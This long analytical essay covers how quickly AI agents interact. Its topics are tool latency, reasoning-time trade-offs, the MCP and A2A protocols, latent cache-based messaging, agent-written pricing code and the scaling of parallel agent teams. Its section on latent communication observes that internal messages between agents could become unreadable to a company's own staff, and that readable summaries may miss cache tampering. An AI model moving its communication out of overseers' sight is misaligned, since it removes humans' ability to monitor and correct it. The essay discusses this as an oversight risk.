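Most of the difference probably comes from the work the agents are doing. A test suite or a training run can take minutes, whichever model started it. In the developers' logs, the median step spent 4.9 seconds on generation and 0.1 seconds on tools, but the averages were 11.5 and 16.8 seconds because a few tool calls took very long. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time.

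Agents that quote prices and book deliveries mostly query databases, so their share is probably near the lower end. The 16% in *SPORK* is the closest match, but *SPORK* gave those database calls a simulated minimum delay of 2 seconds, so the figure partly reflects that assumption.

Whole steps are easier to compare. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million model requests from a large commercial agent platform. While an agent worked without human input, the median time from the start of one request to the start of the next was 8.3 seconds, and one interval in ten exceeded 51 seconds. The open models in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* took 6.0 to 7.2 steps a minute, or one every 8 to 10 seconds. At that pace, a reply that needs two steps, a stock query and then an offer, takes about 17 to 20 seconds.

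### What faster generation changes

Suppose the supplier's agent generates 1,000 reasoning tokens and a 200-token offer, and tool calls and network delays add a total of 2 seconds. The table uses the speeds of standard GPT-5.6 Sol, its Ultrafast version and the Taalas chip. For simplicity, it leaves out queueing and prefill.

| Tokens a second | Generation (s) | Whole exchange (s) | Share not spent generating |
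|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 22.2 | 24.2 | 8% |
| 750 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 56% |
| 17,000 | 0.07 | 2.07 | 97% |

Generation is 315 times as fast in the last row as in the first, but the exchange is only 12 times as fast. Going from 750 to 17,000 tokens a second saves a second and a half. A negotiation of twelve such messages would take nearly five minutes at the lowest speed, 43 seconds at the middle one and 25 seconds at the highest. Beyond about 1,000 tokens a second, a developer who wants faster exchanges gains more by shortening the other two seconds.

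OpenAI served its earlier flagship models at about 65 tokens a second and wanted more than 1,000 for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on fast chips from Cerebras. At that speed, OpenAI's own interface software became the bottleneck. The company replaced separate requests with a connection that stays open, and says that this and other changes cut the overhead per round trip by 80% and the time to the first token by half. InfoQ (2026) reports that latency fell by up to 40% in early production use, which is a better guide to what customers notice.

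Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had a similar experience with its model SWE-1.5, which runs at up to 950 tokens a second, according to *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Willison, 2025). Cognition rewrote the software that checks code and runs commands, saving up to 2 seconds per step. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* reports that the company also trained small search models to issue many tool calls at once and finish in fewer rounds, because each round adds a prefill, a network trip and more decoding.

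The 2 seconds in the example can therefore be reduced. If engineers cut them to 0.4, the three exchanges would take 22.6, 2.0 and 0.5 seconds, bringing the fastest below one second. But engineers can only speed up software they control. If the supplier's agent has to ask a bank or a haulage firm, it must wait for their systems to respond.

### Thinking longer or answering sooner

The example assumed 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but developers can choose how much a model reasons. Each further 1,000 tokens delays the reply by 18.5 seconds at 54 tokens a second and by 1.3 seconds at 750. More reasoning often produces a better answer, but prices, stock and rival offers may change in the meantime. The best amount of reasoning depends on how hard the decision is and how quickly the situation changes.

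Kang, Zhang and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated stock market in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025). They replayed one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares, second by second, to agents built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Whenever a large enough gap opened between buying and selling prices, the agents decided whether to trade, and the simulator gave better prices to those that answered sooner. The researchers varied speed by changing the model's size and the number of bits used to store each weight.

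| Model | Average bits per weight | Response time (ms) | Daily return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 16 | 1,302 | 17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8 | 801 | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 | 26.5% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 | −12.9% |

The larger model earned more as it became faster, until compression made its decisions worse. At 623 milliseconds its return fell to 12.9%, and at 558 milliseconds it earned nothing. The smaller model lost money, and it lost more at 8 bits than at 16 even though it answered faster. In the video game *Street Fighter*, where decisions are simpler, a model with 3 billion parameters did best, answering in 195 milliseconds. A model half that size answered in 142 milliseconds and did worse, partly because the game accepts only about five actions a second.

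The returns are weak evidence about real markets because they come from two shares on a single day, the simulator was designed to reward speed, and the researchers chose the best compression setting on the same test that they report. The useful result is that speed and judgement both mattered, and the best balance between them differed between the two tasks. The experiment also shows that in 2025 language models could already make simple decisions in well under a second, usually on a consumer graphics card.

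The delay caused by reasoning is easier to see on harder problems. For *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running while the agent thinks: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens so that the results would not depend on the hardware. If the model ran out of tokens before producing a move, the game made a default move.

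A DeepSeek model that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per move. With 4,000 tokens it scored 0.05, because it kept acting on positions that no longer existed. A DeepSeek model that skipped the long reasoning answered in time, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones. The researchers also ran both models at once and let the fast one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. This pair scored 0.58 under the tightest time limit and 0.50 on the hardest levels.

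These games were slow by human standards. DeepSeek's service generated about 21 tokens a second, so the allowance of 4,000 tokens took over three minutes. It would take 5.3 seconds at 750 tokens a second and 0.24 seconds at 17,000. This is good evidence that faster chips would help, because a model could finish the same reasoning before the situation changes.

Training can also reduce the amount of reasoning a model needs. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on the games Frogger and Snake while the games kept running. They gradually lowered the model's allowance from 1,600 tokens per game update, and inserted each new position into its input while it was still reasoning. When the allowance fell from 400 tokens to 50, a model trained without time pressure lost at least 97% of its reward. The model trained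 under time pressure lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on an unfamiliar one. Even at 50 tokens, which take less than a second to generate at 54 tokens a second, it matched or beat a version that did no reasoning. Brief reasoning can therefore be worth the delay, at least in simple games that the model has practised.

### Could capable agents deal with each other in under a second?

Faster chips alone may not bring exchanges between capable agents below a second. If tools, network, queueing and prefill take half a second, the remaining half-second allows 27 tokens at 54 tokens a second, 375 at 750 and 8,500 at 17,000. The median model call on the commercial platform produced 188 tokens, so 750 tokens a second would be enough for a short reply with little reasoning. But the time taken by the other steps depends on software, and in the developers' logs the wait before Codex's first token was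 several times longer than a second.

Others reply that many exchanges need neither a large model nor any reasoning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, tested this on tasks close to ordinary business, such as deciding when a call centre's recorder must pause because a customer is reading out card details. Software keeps applying the model's last decision until a new one arrives, so a correct answer becomes wrong if it arrives too late or stays in force too long. Lin and Wang therefore measured the share of time during which the decision in force was correct. For a model that never errs, this is

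share of time correct = 1 − (number of periods × delay) / total time

where a new period begins whenever the correct decision changes. The formula holds as long as the delay is shorter than every period. If the correct decision changes every 10 seconds, a perfect model that takes 2.35 seconds is right 76.5% of the time, and one that takes 0.23 seconds is right 97.7% of the time.

The tests included OpenAI models with little or no reasoning and Jev, a commercial model that only chooses between given options. The last column shows averages across situations that update at intervals from half a second to eight seconds.

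| Model | Median response (s) | Correct if time is ignored | Correct while in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 2.35 | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning | 2.13 | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | About 1.4 | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 2.44 | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | About 1.3 | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | 0.23 | 62.4% | 58.5% |

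Skipping reasoning helped Terra slightly but badly hurt Luna's judgement, and even then neither answered within a second. Jev answered in 0.23 seconds, including network time, so a service built for speed can keep all the overheads small. But Jev was wrong more than a third of the time, and it leads only when situations change quickly. With eight seconds between updates, Astra did best and was right 87.5% of the time.

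Skipping reasoning can also make a job take longer, because the extra steps it causes can outweigh the time saved on each one. Yuan and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 4 averaged 18 turns on data-analysis tasks with reasoning and 109 without, mainly because it repeated failed edits.

The reply is therefore right about a limited class of exchanges, where the messages are in ordinary language but the decision is simple, such as confirming a delivery slot or sorting an enquiry.

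Lin and Wang calculated that pairing a fast model with a slower one that corrects it would raise the best score in their test to 69.5%. They used separate recordings and did not run the two models together. Pairing can also lower a score, because a slow correction can overwrite a newer and better decision. With one second between updates, letting the slower model, Terra, overwrite newer decisions by the faster model, Jev, reduced Jev's score from 56.7% to 49.4%.

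Corrections also work only for decisions an agent can take back. Lin and Wang note that one-time actions, such as submitting a payment, need a different kind of test. A supplier's agent can correct a provisional price two seconds later, but not a binding one. For binding commitments, the slower model has to finish before the agent answers, so all of its reasoning time adds to the length of the exchange.

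## Can agents deal with each other without generating text?

To make an offer, a supplier's agent has to have its model write it one token at a time, and the purchasing agent's model then has to process it. Developers can avoid some of this work in three ways. They can connect the agents through a shared protocol, so that nobody has to carry messages between them. They can pass one model's internal numbers to another instead of words. Or they can let an agent write an ordinary program that handles the exchange without calling a language model.

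### How protocols connect agents

*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps, which the user then carries out one by one. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications directly to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a stock database, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's software that calls them.

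Under the version of the Model Context Protocol released in July 2026, the client starts a stock query by asking the server for a list of its tools and adding the list to the model's input. When the model needs the stock level, it generates the name of the tool and the details of the query, such as a product number. The client sends these to the server in a short web request labelled "tools/call". The server runs the query and returns the result, which the client adds to the input for the next model call. The client can also ask in advance what the server supports, but according to Model Context Protocol (2026) this step is optional, because each request now carries everything the server needs.

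Some calls cannot finish at once. If a tool needs confirmation from the user, the server replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to let users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data. For a long job, the server can return a task handle, which the client uses to check the job until it finishes or to cancel it. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* notes that the server decides which calls to handle as tasks.

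MCP mainly connects agents to tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, connects them to other agents. The forty-chair purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The purchasing agent's software fetches the supplier's *agent card* from a standard address on the supplier's website. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes the card as a file that gives an agent's identity, its abilities, where to reach it and how to log in.
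2. The software sends the question about the chairs with an operation called SendMessage. A message can contain text, files or structured data, such as a table of quantities.
3. The supplier's server creates a *task* with its own ID and marks it as submitted, then as working. The supplier's agent may check its stock through MCP at this point.
4. The purchasing agent's software follows the task by asking for its status at intervals, or by opening a stream through which the server sends updates as they occur.
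5. The server marks the task as completed and returns the offer as an *artifact*, the protocol's term for what a task produces.

The buyer's software does not have to stay connected. Tyk's *A2A protocol* also lists operations for push notifications, which let the supplier's server contact the buyer later. This suits jobs that take hours, such as when a sales manager has to approve the discount.

### What the protocols save

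Protocols save the most time by removing the need for a person to relay messages between agents. Someone who took half a minute to copy each of twelve messages between two chat windows would add six minutes to a negotiation that the agents could finish in about five. Protocols also save programmers from building a separate connection for every pair of systems, which affects how many agents can deal with each other more than how fast they do it.

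Generating a message takes the same time whether it travels by email or through A2A. At 54 tokens a second, a 200-token offer takes 3.7 seconds, and even a 30-token tool call takes more than half a second. The new version of MCP shortens other parts of the exchange. It drops an opening handshake, which saves some network delay, and servers now list their tools in a fixed order, so providers can reuse more of their cached prefill.

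A protocol can also add delay. If the client checks on a task every five seconds, it sees a finished result two and a half seconds late on average. Streaming avoids this delay, but both protocols include features for handling tasks, which suggests that their designers expect many jobs to run far longer than a person's reaction time.

MCP is widely used. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, and the Python and TypeScript versions had each passed a billion in total. Downloads exaggerate use, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Better evidence comes from Honeycomb, a company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, where agents now make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries. But both figures concern agents calling tools. A2A appears to have no comparable public count, so it is hard to say how often agents from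 different companies deal with each other.

### Passing internal state in place of words

Each layer of a model turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a hidden state. From this it computes two more lists, the key and the value, which the model stores in a key-value cache. When the model processes later tokens, it compares them with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then uses the matching values. A second copy of the same model that receives the cache can continue as if it had read the text itself.

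Latent communication lets agents exchange information without writing or reading text. The sender's software passes hidden states or a cache to the receiver's software, which inserts them into its own model's computation. Liu (2026) surveyed eighteen works on the subject in *Beyond tokens* and found that most methods assume both agents run the same model.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected different models in *Cache-to-Cache*. Both models read the question, then a small trained network, the fuser, converts the first model's cache into a form that suits the second model and adds the result to the second model's own cache. In one test with two very small models, the text version took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the first model to write an 80-token explanation. The cache version took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to fuse the caches and 308 to write a 12-token final answer.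 Over all the main tests, Cache-to-Cache was on average 2.5 times as fast as text and 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed much of the reasoning text as well. Their system, LatentMAS, runs several copies of one model in roles such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Instead of picking a token, each copy multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix to convert it to the form the first layer expects, then feeds the result back in as the next input. Each copy takes up to 80 of these latent steps and passes its whole cache to the next copy. Only the last copy writes text. Teams working this way were 4 to 4.3 times as fast as teams whose members wrote to each other, and 2.8% to 4.6% more accurate.

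The latent steps still have to run one after another. In *Thought Blocks*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the state those steps would end in, so a sender can produce its message in a single pass. With four agents, this method was on average 8.6 times as fast as text and 2.5 times as fast as LatentMAS, and its accuracy was less than a percentage point below that of either.

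The table gives one result for each method, including how a single model did without a partner. The LatentMAS times are for a whole run of the test, and the other times are for one question.

| Method and test | One model alone | Several, using text | Several, using latent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, general knowledge | 0.31 s, 35.5% correct | 1.60 s, 41.0% | 0.45 s, 42.9% |
| LatentMAS with Qwen3 8B, advanced science | 813 s, 39.9% | 5,771 s, 43.4% | 854 s, 45.5% |
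| Thought Blocks with Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 2.18 s, 69.1% | 16.09 s, 74.9% | 0.85 s, 73.8% |

In the last row, four agents finished a joint task in 0.85 seconds on questions with very short answers, so language-model agents can already complete an interaction at around the reaction threshold. The same method took 13 to 16 seconds with Mistral 7B, which wrote about 280 tokens per question. Teams whose agents write to each other are slow, and latent messages remove most of the delay that teamwork adds. But on the science test, a team using latent messages was no faster than one model working alone.

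How much this would save in a large system depends on what the agents use their tokens for. Guan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages and generated 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 tokens per message, in their work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Unless the messages were very long, most of the output was reasoning and other work, so replacing only the messages would have saved little. Methods that also replace written reasoning, as LatentMAS does, could save far more if they work on problems that hard.

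### Does the receiver use the message?

A receiver may score higher on a test because the extra numbers help in some general way, whatever they contain, rather than because it learned anything from the sender. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) checked for this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving receivers the cache from a different question.

In one set of tests, only the sender saw the facts needed for the answer, which were random pairings of made-up words. With the right cache, LatentMAS running on Qwen3 8B answered every question correctly. With a cache that lacked the relevant facts, it scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing among four options, so the cache clearly carried information. But on standard tests, where the receiver could work out the answer alone, the right cache raised scores on the Qwen3 models by at most 2.8 percentage points over the wrong one. On medical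 questions, blanking out the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while swapping in the wrong one lowered it by only 0.4.

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. Latent messages raised Qwen3 4B's score by 15 points, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem.

The evidence for Cache-to-Cache is weaker. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that its published fuser passed on the sender's private facts. The test may be harsh, since Fu and colleagues designed the system for two models that read the same question. But even in their own results, pairing a receiver with a copy of itself produced about three quarters of the improvement that came from pairing it with a different model. Average accuracy over four tests was 41.5% for a fine-tuned receiver working alone, 46.4% for a receiver paired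 with a copy of itself, and 48.0% for a receiver paired with a different model.

These findings undermine the accuracy claims more than the speed claims. They also suggest that latent messages would be useful between agents that each know things the other does not, such as a buyer and a supplier, because LatentMAS's cache carried information almost perfectly in that situation.

### Who could use latent messages

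In LatentMAS, the cache covers everything the sender has read, including its standing instructions. A supplier's agent that passed on its cache might therefore give away the lowest price it was willing to accept. Under the A2A specification, agents instead work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. Accepting a stranger's cache is also risky, because it goes straight into the model's computation. Liu advises developers to treat such a channel as an untrusted interface whenever it crosses between organisations.

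Latent communication also requires access to both models' internals. *LatComm* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long articles three times as fast as one that passes the text between models, but it cannot work with models that are available only through a text interface. That rules out most outside use of the leading commercial models. The companies that run those models could still use latent messages among their own agents.

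The need for matching models looks less permanent. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, trained networks to translate caches between Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Models that received a translated cache kept 95% of the accuracy they had when they read the text themselves. They scored 57.6% on average, compared with 39.1% for the best earlier method. All of these experiments used small models, of at most 14 billion parameters, and mostly tested them on questions with short answers.

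Size is a further obstacle. Liu gives a condition for when sending internal state is worthwhile:

time saved > set-up time + S / B + alignment time + insertion time

Here S is the size of the state and B the bandwidth of the connection. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cache takes up about 250 kilobytes per token at 8 bits per number, or about 500 at the model's standard 16 bits. The text of a token takes about four bytes. At 8 bits, a cache covering 1,000 tokens is about 250 megabytes, which takes 2 seconds to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. If it replaces a 200-token message, it saves 3.7 seconds of writing at 54 tokens a second, but only 0.27 seconds at 750. So over a slow connection, faster chips remove the reason for using latent messages. Inside a data centre, a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second would deliver the cache in 5 milliseconds, so sending it would save time at either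 writing speed. Thought Blocks would need much less bandwidth, since each message covers only a few token positions.

For these reasons, latent communication is most likely among agents that one company runs on machines close together. Outsiders would then see only the agents' final messages. The company's own staff could not read the internal ones either, however slowly the agents worked, so the reading threshold would no longer depend on speed.

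Developers can let people see some of what the agents exchange. Zou and colleagues added a debug mode that turns latent thoughts back into text, although using it on every message would add back much of the time spent generating text. Liu suggests sending a short readable statement along with the latent detail. The statement would have to match the detail, and Liu cites evidence that checking the text alone can miss tampering with the cache.

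### Handing the exchange to ordinary code

A language model does not have to take part in every exchange. The supplier's agent could spend a few minutes writing a pricing program, test it on past orders and leave it to answer requests. A simple pricing rule takes a few hundred processor operations, which run in well under a microsecond. Because these exchanges involve no queueing, prefill or generation, almost all of the remaining time is network delay and any database queries. If the model spends 100 seconds writing a program that answers a million requests, the writing time averages a tenth of a millisecond per request.

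Suppose two suppliers' agents have each written a program that undercuts the other's price by 1% until it reaches a floor of £70. Starting from £100, the programs reach the floor after 36 price changes. If the agents instead took 17 to 20 seconds over each reply, as current ones would with a stock query, they would need ten to twelve minutes. The programs would finish in under 4 milliseconds if they ran in the same data centre and each change took 100 microseconds. With 6,000 kilometres of cable between them, they would need about a second. Interaction at this speed requires no improvement in language models, because the models wrote the programs beforehand.

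MCP and A2A make it easier for agents to deal with each other without generating text. An MCP call is a web request, which a program can send as easily as a model can. Zheng and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 seconds between requests. At that rate, an agent that checks a hundred suppliers' stock one call at a time needs 14 minutes. A script that makes the same calls in a row, at 50 milliseconds each, needs 5 seconds. A2A does not require agents to reveal how they work, so a buyer may be unable to tell whether a model or a fixed rule produced an offer.

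An agent can also change only the settings of existing software, such as the minimum price and the discount for large orders. A person can check a few numbers much more easily than a new program, though the software acts on them just as fast.

In either case the model becomes a supervisor that checks the results from time to time and revises the program or the settings. At 100 microseconds per action, a program can act 83,000 times in the 8.3 seconds between two model requests, so the model may also intervene too late. Faster generation would shorten that gap but not eliminate it. Only a limit built into the program, such as a maximum number of price changes per minute, works at the program's speed, and the agent or its owner has to think of it in advance.

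Programs that agents write to deal with each other can fairly be called conventional automation. Airlines, online shops and trading firms have run pricing programs for decades, and a running program works the same way whoever wrote it. Two fixed programs also aren't agents in the sense of a language model that reads each result and chooses the next action. By that definition, agent-written code is no evidence that language models themselves will interact at machine speed.

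It is less convincing as a reason not to worry, because having agents write the programs could change how much of this automation there is and how it behaves. A small furniture supplier probably wouldn't pay a programmer to automate its chair sales, but it might let an agent spend a few minutes on the job. An agent could also rewrite the program every hour. An average reader needs more than a minute and a half to read 500 tokens of ordinary prose, and much longer to check 500 tokens of code. And if a few leading models write most of these programs, the programs may share the same rules and the same mistakes, as in Johnson's crowding.

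These are predictions, and there is little direct evidence of how often agents already write code that bargains with other companies' software. The technical requirements are modest, since agents routinely write and run programs, and ordinary code has long been able to interact faster than people can follow. It is less clear whether owners will let a program that no person has reviewed make binding commitments on their behalf.

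## Do many slow agents working in parallel outpace people anyway?

Enough slow agents can together produce more than people can follow, although adding agents doesn't make any reply arrive sooner. Suppose agents for a thousand offices are all buying chairs at the same time, using GPT-5.6 Sol at its standard speed. Each negotiation takes twelve messages, one after another, and lasts nearly five minutes. Together the buyers' and suppliers' agents send about 41 messages a second. Nobody could read them all, but each office manager would have almost five minutes to stop their own purchase.

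### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The best-documented large run is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. Roughly 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

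The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, so that some looked for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof. Spread over 88 hours and 10,000 agents, the 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens of this run give rough averages:

| | All agents together | One agent |
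|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 410,000 a second | 41 a second |
| Messages sent | 8.5 a second | One every 20 minutes |
| Readers required to keep up | 77,000 | 8 |

Individually, the agents wrote only about as fast as an ordinary cloud service, and a person could easily answer one message every 20 minutes. But one agent writing at that speed would have needed a century to produce as much text as they did together. Reading it all would take one person about 3,300 years of eight-hour working days. Patel (2026) makes a similar estimate of 4,000 years of full-time human thinking in *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems.

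Nobody had to read it all, because the result was a 166-page paper with a proof that a computer could check. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that formalising the paper by hand would take 132,800 hours, or 800 hours per page. This assumes that a research paper takes 20 times as much effort per page as an undergraduate textbook, which is a guess. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the agents did the job nearly 800 times as fast. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question, which takes far less reading. Few business decisions have a comparable check, so a purchasing department could not rely on one.

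OpenAI's staff also steered the run as it went. They moved agents from other problems, switched to a newer version of the model, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". The agents were far past the reading threshold, but people had days to redirect them.

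Cost limits how often anyone can do this. Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, though OpenAI used an unreleased model that may have cost it more or less to run.

### What a trillion tokens a day means

In quantitative finance, Third Moment Research reportedly runs 10,000 agents that together use a trillion tokens a day, or 100 million each. Someone who reads 5.3 tokens a second for eight hours covers about 150,000 tokens, so reading the full trillion in a day would take more than six million people.

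Most of those trillion tokens cannot be new text. To write 100 million tokens a day, an agent would have to generate almost 1,160 a second without stopping, which is faster than even the Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The total probably includes input, most of which the provider counts again at every step, even when it is cached and doesn't have to be processed again.

If the proportions were the same as in the coding logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, with fewer than 900 new tokens in 120,000 of input and 184 of output per step, a trillion tokens would break down like this:

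| What to count | Tokens a day | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|
| All input and output | 1 trillion | 6.6 million |
| New input and output | Up to 9 billion | Up to 59,000 |
| Output only | 1.5 billion | 10,000 |

On this estimate, each agent would write enough to keep one person reading full-time. Financial research may involve shorter inputs than programming, which would make the share of new text larger, so the last two rows could be several times too low. They are still a better guide than the first row to how much people would have to read.

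The correction also makes OpenAI's run look larger than Third Moment's, although Third Moment's headline figure is much bigger. OpenAI's 130 billion tokens were all output, and its agents wrote about 35 billion a day, more than 20 times the estimated output of Third Moment's agents.

### Agents in ordinary work

Few organisations run 10,000 agents, but a handful per person is enough to cross the reading threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less time than its staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures running time, or 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work, and does not mean that agents did three times as much research. The ratio is about one agent per researcher running day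 and night.

Use varies widely between people. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, while the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top bills had reached $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that, across the whole company, the top 1% of daily Codex users regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day by June. Over an eight-hour day, that would be seven or eight agents at a time.

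A typical agent on the commercial platform that Zheng and colleagues studied produced about 23 tokens a second, including the time between model calls. At that rate, 24.8 agent-hours would produce about 2 million tokens, enough to occupy 13 full-time readers, and 60 agent-hours would produce enough for 32. These estimates combine figures from different companies and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even then the average researcher could not read everything.

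In the six months to the summer, researchers still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. So people follow their agents' work closely enough to correct some of it, though counts of successful tasks don't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

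### The longest chain of steps

The main argument against treating parallel agents as fast is that some steps have to wait for others. The critical path is the longest chain of such steps, and it sets the shortest time in which a job can finish. In the simplest case, where the rest of the work divides evenly,

time with n agents = sequential work + parallel work / n

A job that takes one agent ten hours, one of which must be done sequentially, takes nine agents two hours. With 10,000 agents it still takes one hour and three seconds, and no number of agents can bring the time below an hour.

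Agents can do most of a supplier search in parallel, since a hundred of them could each check a different supplier at the same time, but a negotiation is almost entirely sequential because each offer responds to the last.

Even then, the search takes longer than a typical step, which lasts 8.3 seconds, because whoever compares the prices has to wait for the slowest agent. On the platform in Zheng's study, one step in ten took more than 51 seconds. If delays are independent, the chance that at least one agent takes that long is 27% with three agents, 88% with twenty and almost 100% with a hundred. A large team therefore finishes a round much later than its typical member.

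Reasoning is also sequential, because a model builds each thought on the ones before. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe the resulting delay as an eventual bottleneck as models think for longer. A model can instead work in parallel by answering the same question many times and taking the most common answer. This raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped improving before 100 answers. Brown told Patel that teams of agents can get around the delay, but are less efficient than one long chain of thought because no single agent has all the context.

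The Navier–Stokes run fits this pattern. Working in parallel, the agents produced a century's worth of writing in 88 hours, but they still needed those hours to build on earlier findings. Nearly 100 agents had previously settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The problems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the Navier–Stokes run still took days with a hundred times as many agents.

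### What happens as teams grow

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, programming and financial analysis. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team, and gave teams and single agents the same total budget. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

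| Arrangement | Turns per task | Messages per turn | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0 | 46.6% |
| Agents working separately | 11.4 | 0 | 37.0% |
| Agents debating with each other | 26.1 | 0.41 | 47.7% |
| Agents under a coordinator | 27.7 | 0.39 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator and direct contact | 44.3 | 0.24 | 45.2% |

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In that task, one agent could study company filings while others looked at regulatory news and operations. On a planning test based on the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent, which could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. Teams divided up these steps even though they had to happen in order, and spent much of their budget on messages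 about them.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns:

turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

For larger teams, doubling the number of agents multiplies the turns by about 3.3. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, but the researchers tested teams of at most nine. They also suggest that extra messages stop helping at around 0.39 per turn. The evidence for this is weaker, since their curve predicts a 33% success rate for the last arrangement in the table, which reached 45%.

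Performance peaked at seven agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and debating teams peaked earlier with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too little capacity left for its own reasoning. That limit depends heavily on the budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial for the entire team. OpenAI's agents wrote about 13 million tokens each, so the study provides little evidence on whether a very large and expensive team can work.

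Newer experiments differ on where the benefits of adding agents end. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as a library system and a ticket-booking service. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents, then rose. This doesn't measure quality or speed. When a coordinator was in charge of specialised agents, quality and token use were similar to those of other systems, but the work took longer. A coordinator adds steps to the critical path because it has to assign tasks and combine the results.

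*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) simulated agents that lose nothing by helping each other. With most models, 20 agents did more total work than 10. But efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 95.4% to 46.8% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The drop came as agents failed to deal with requests in time, so agents, like people, can evidently fall behind other agents.

Better organisation can postpone these problems. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), a paper from Meta, attributes poor scaling partly to each agent having more and more to read. Its system, which coordinates agents through a shared medium, kept improving up to 128 agents and could tolerate losing some of them midway. *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) reports nearly proportional scaling up to 500 agents, after which the time agents spent reaching agreement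 began to dominate. The success rate fell from 95% with 10 agents to 84% with 1,000, and people occasionally had to step in to break a deadlock.

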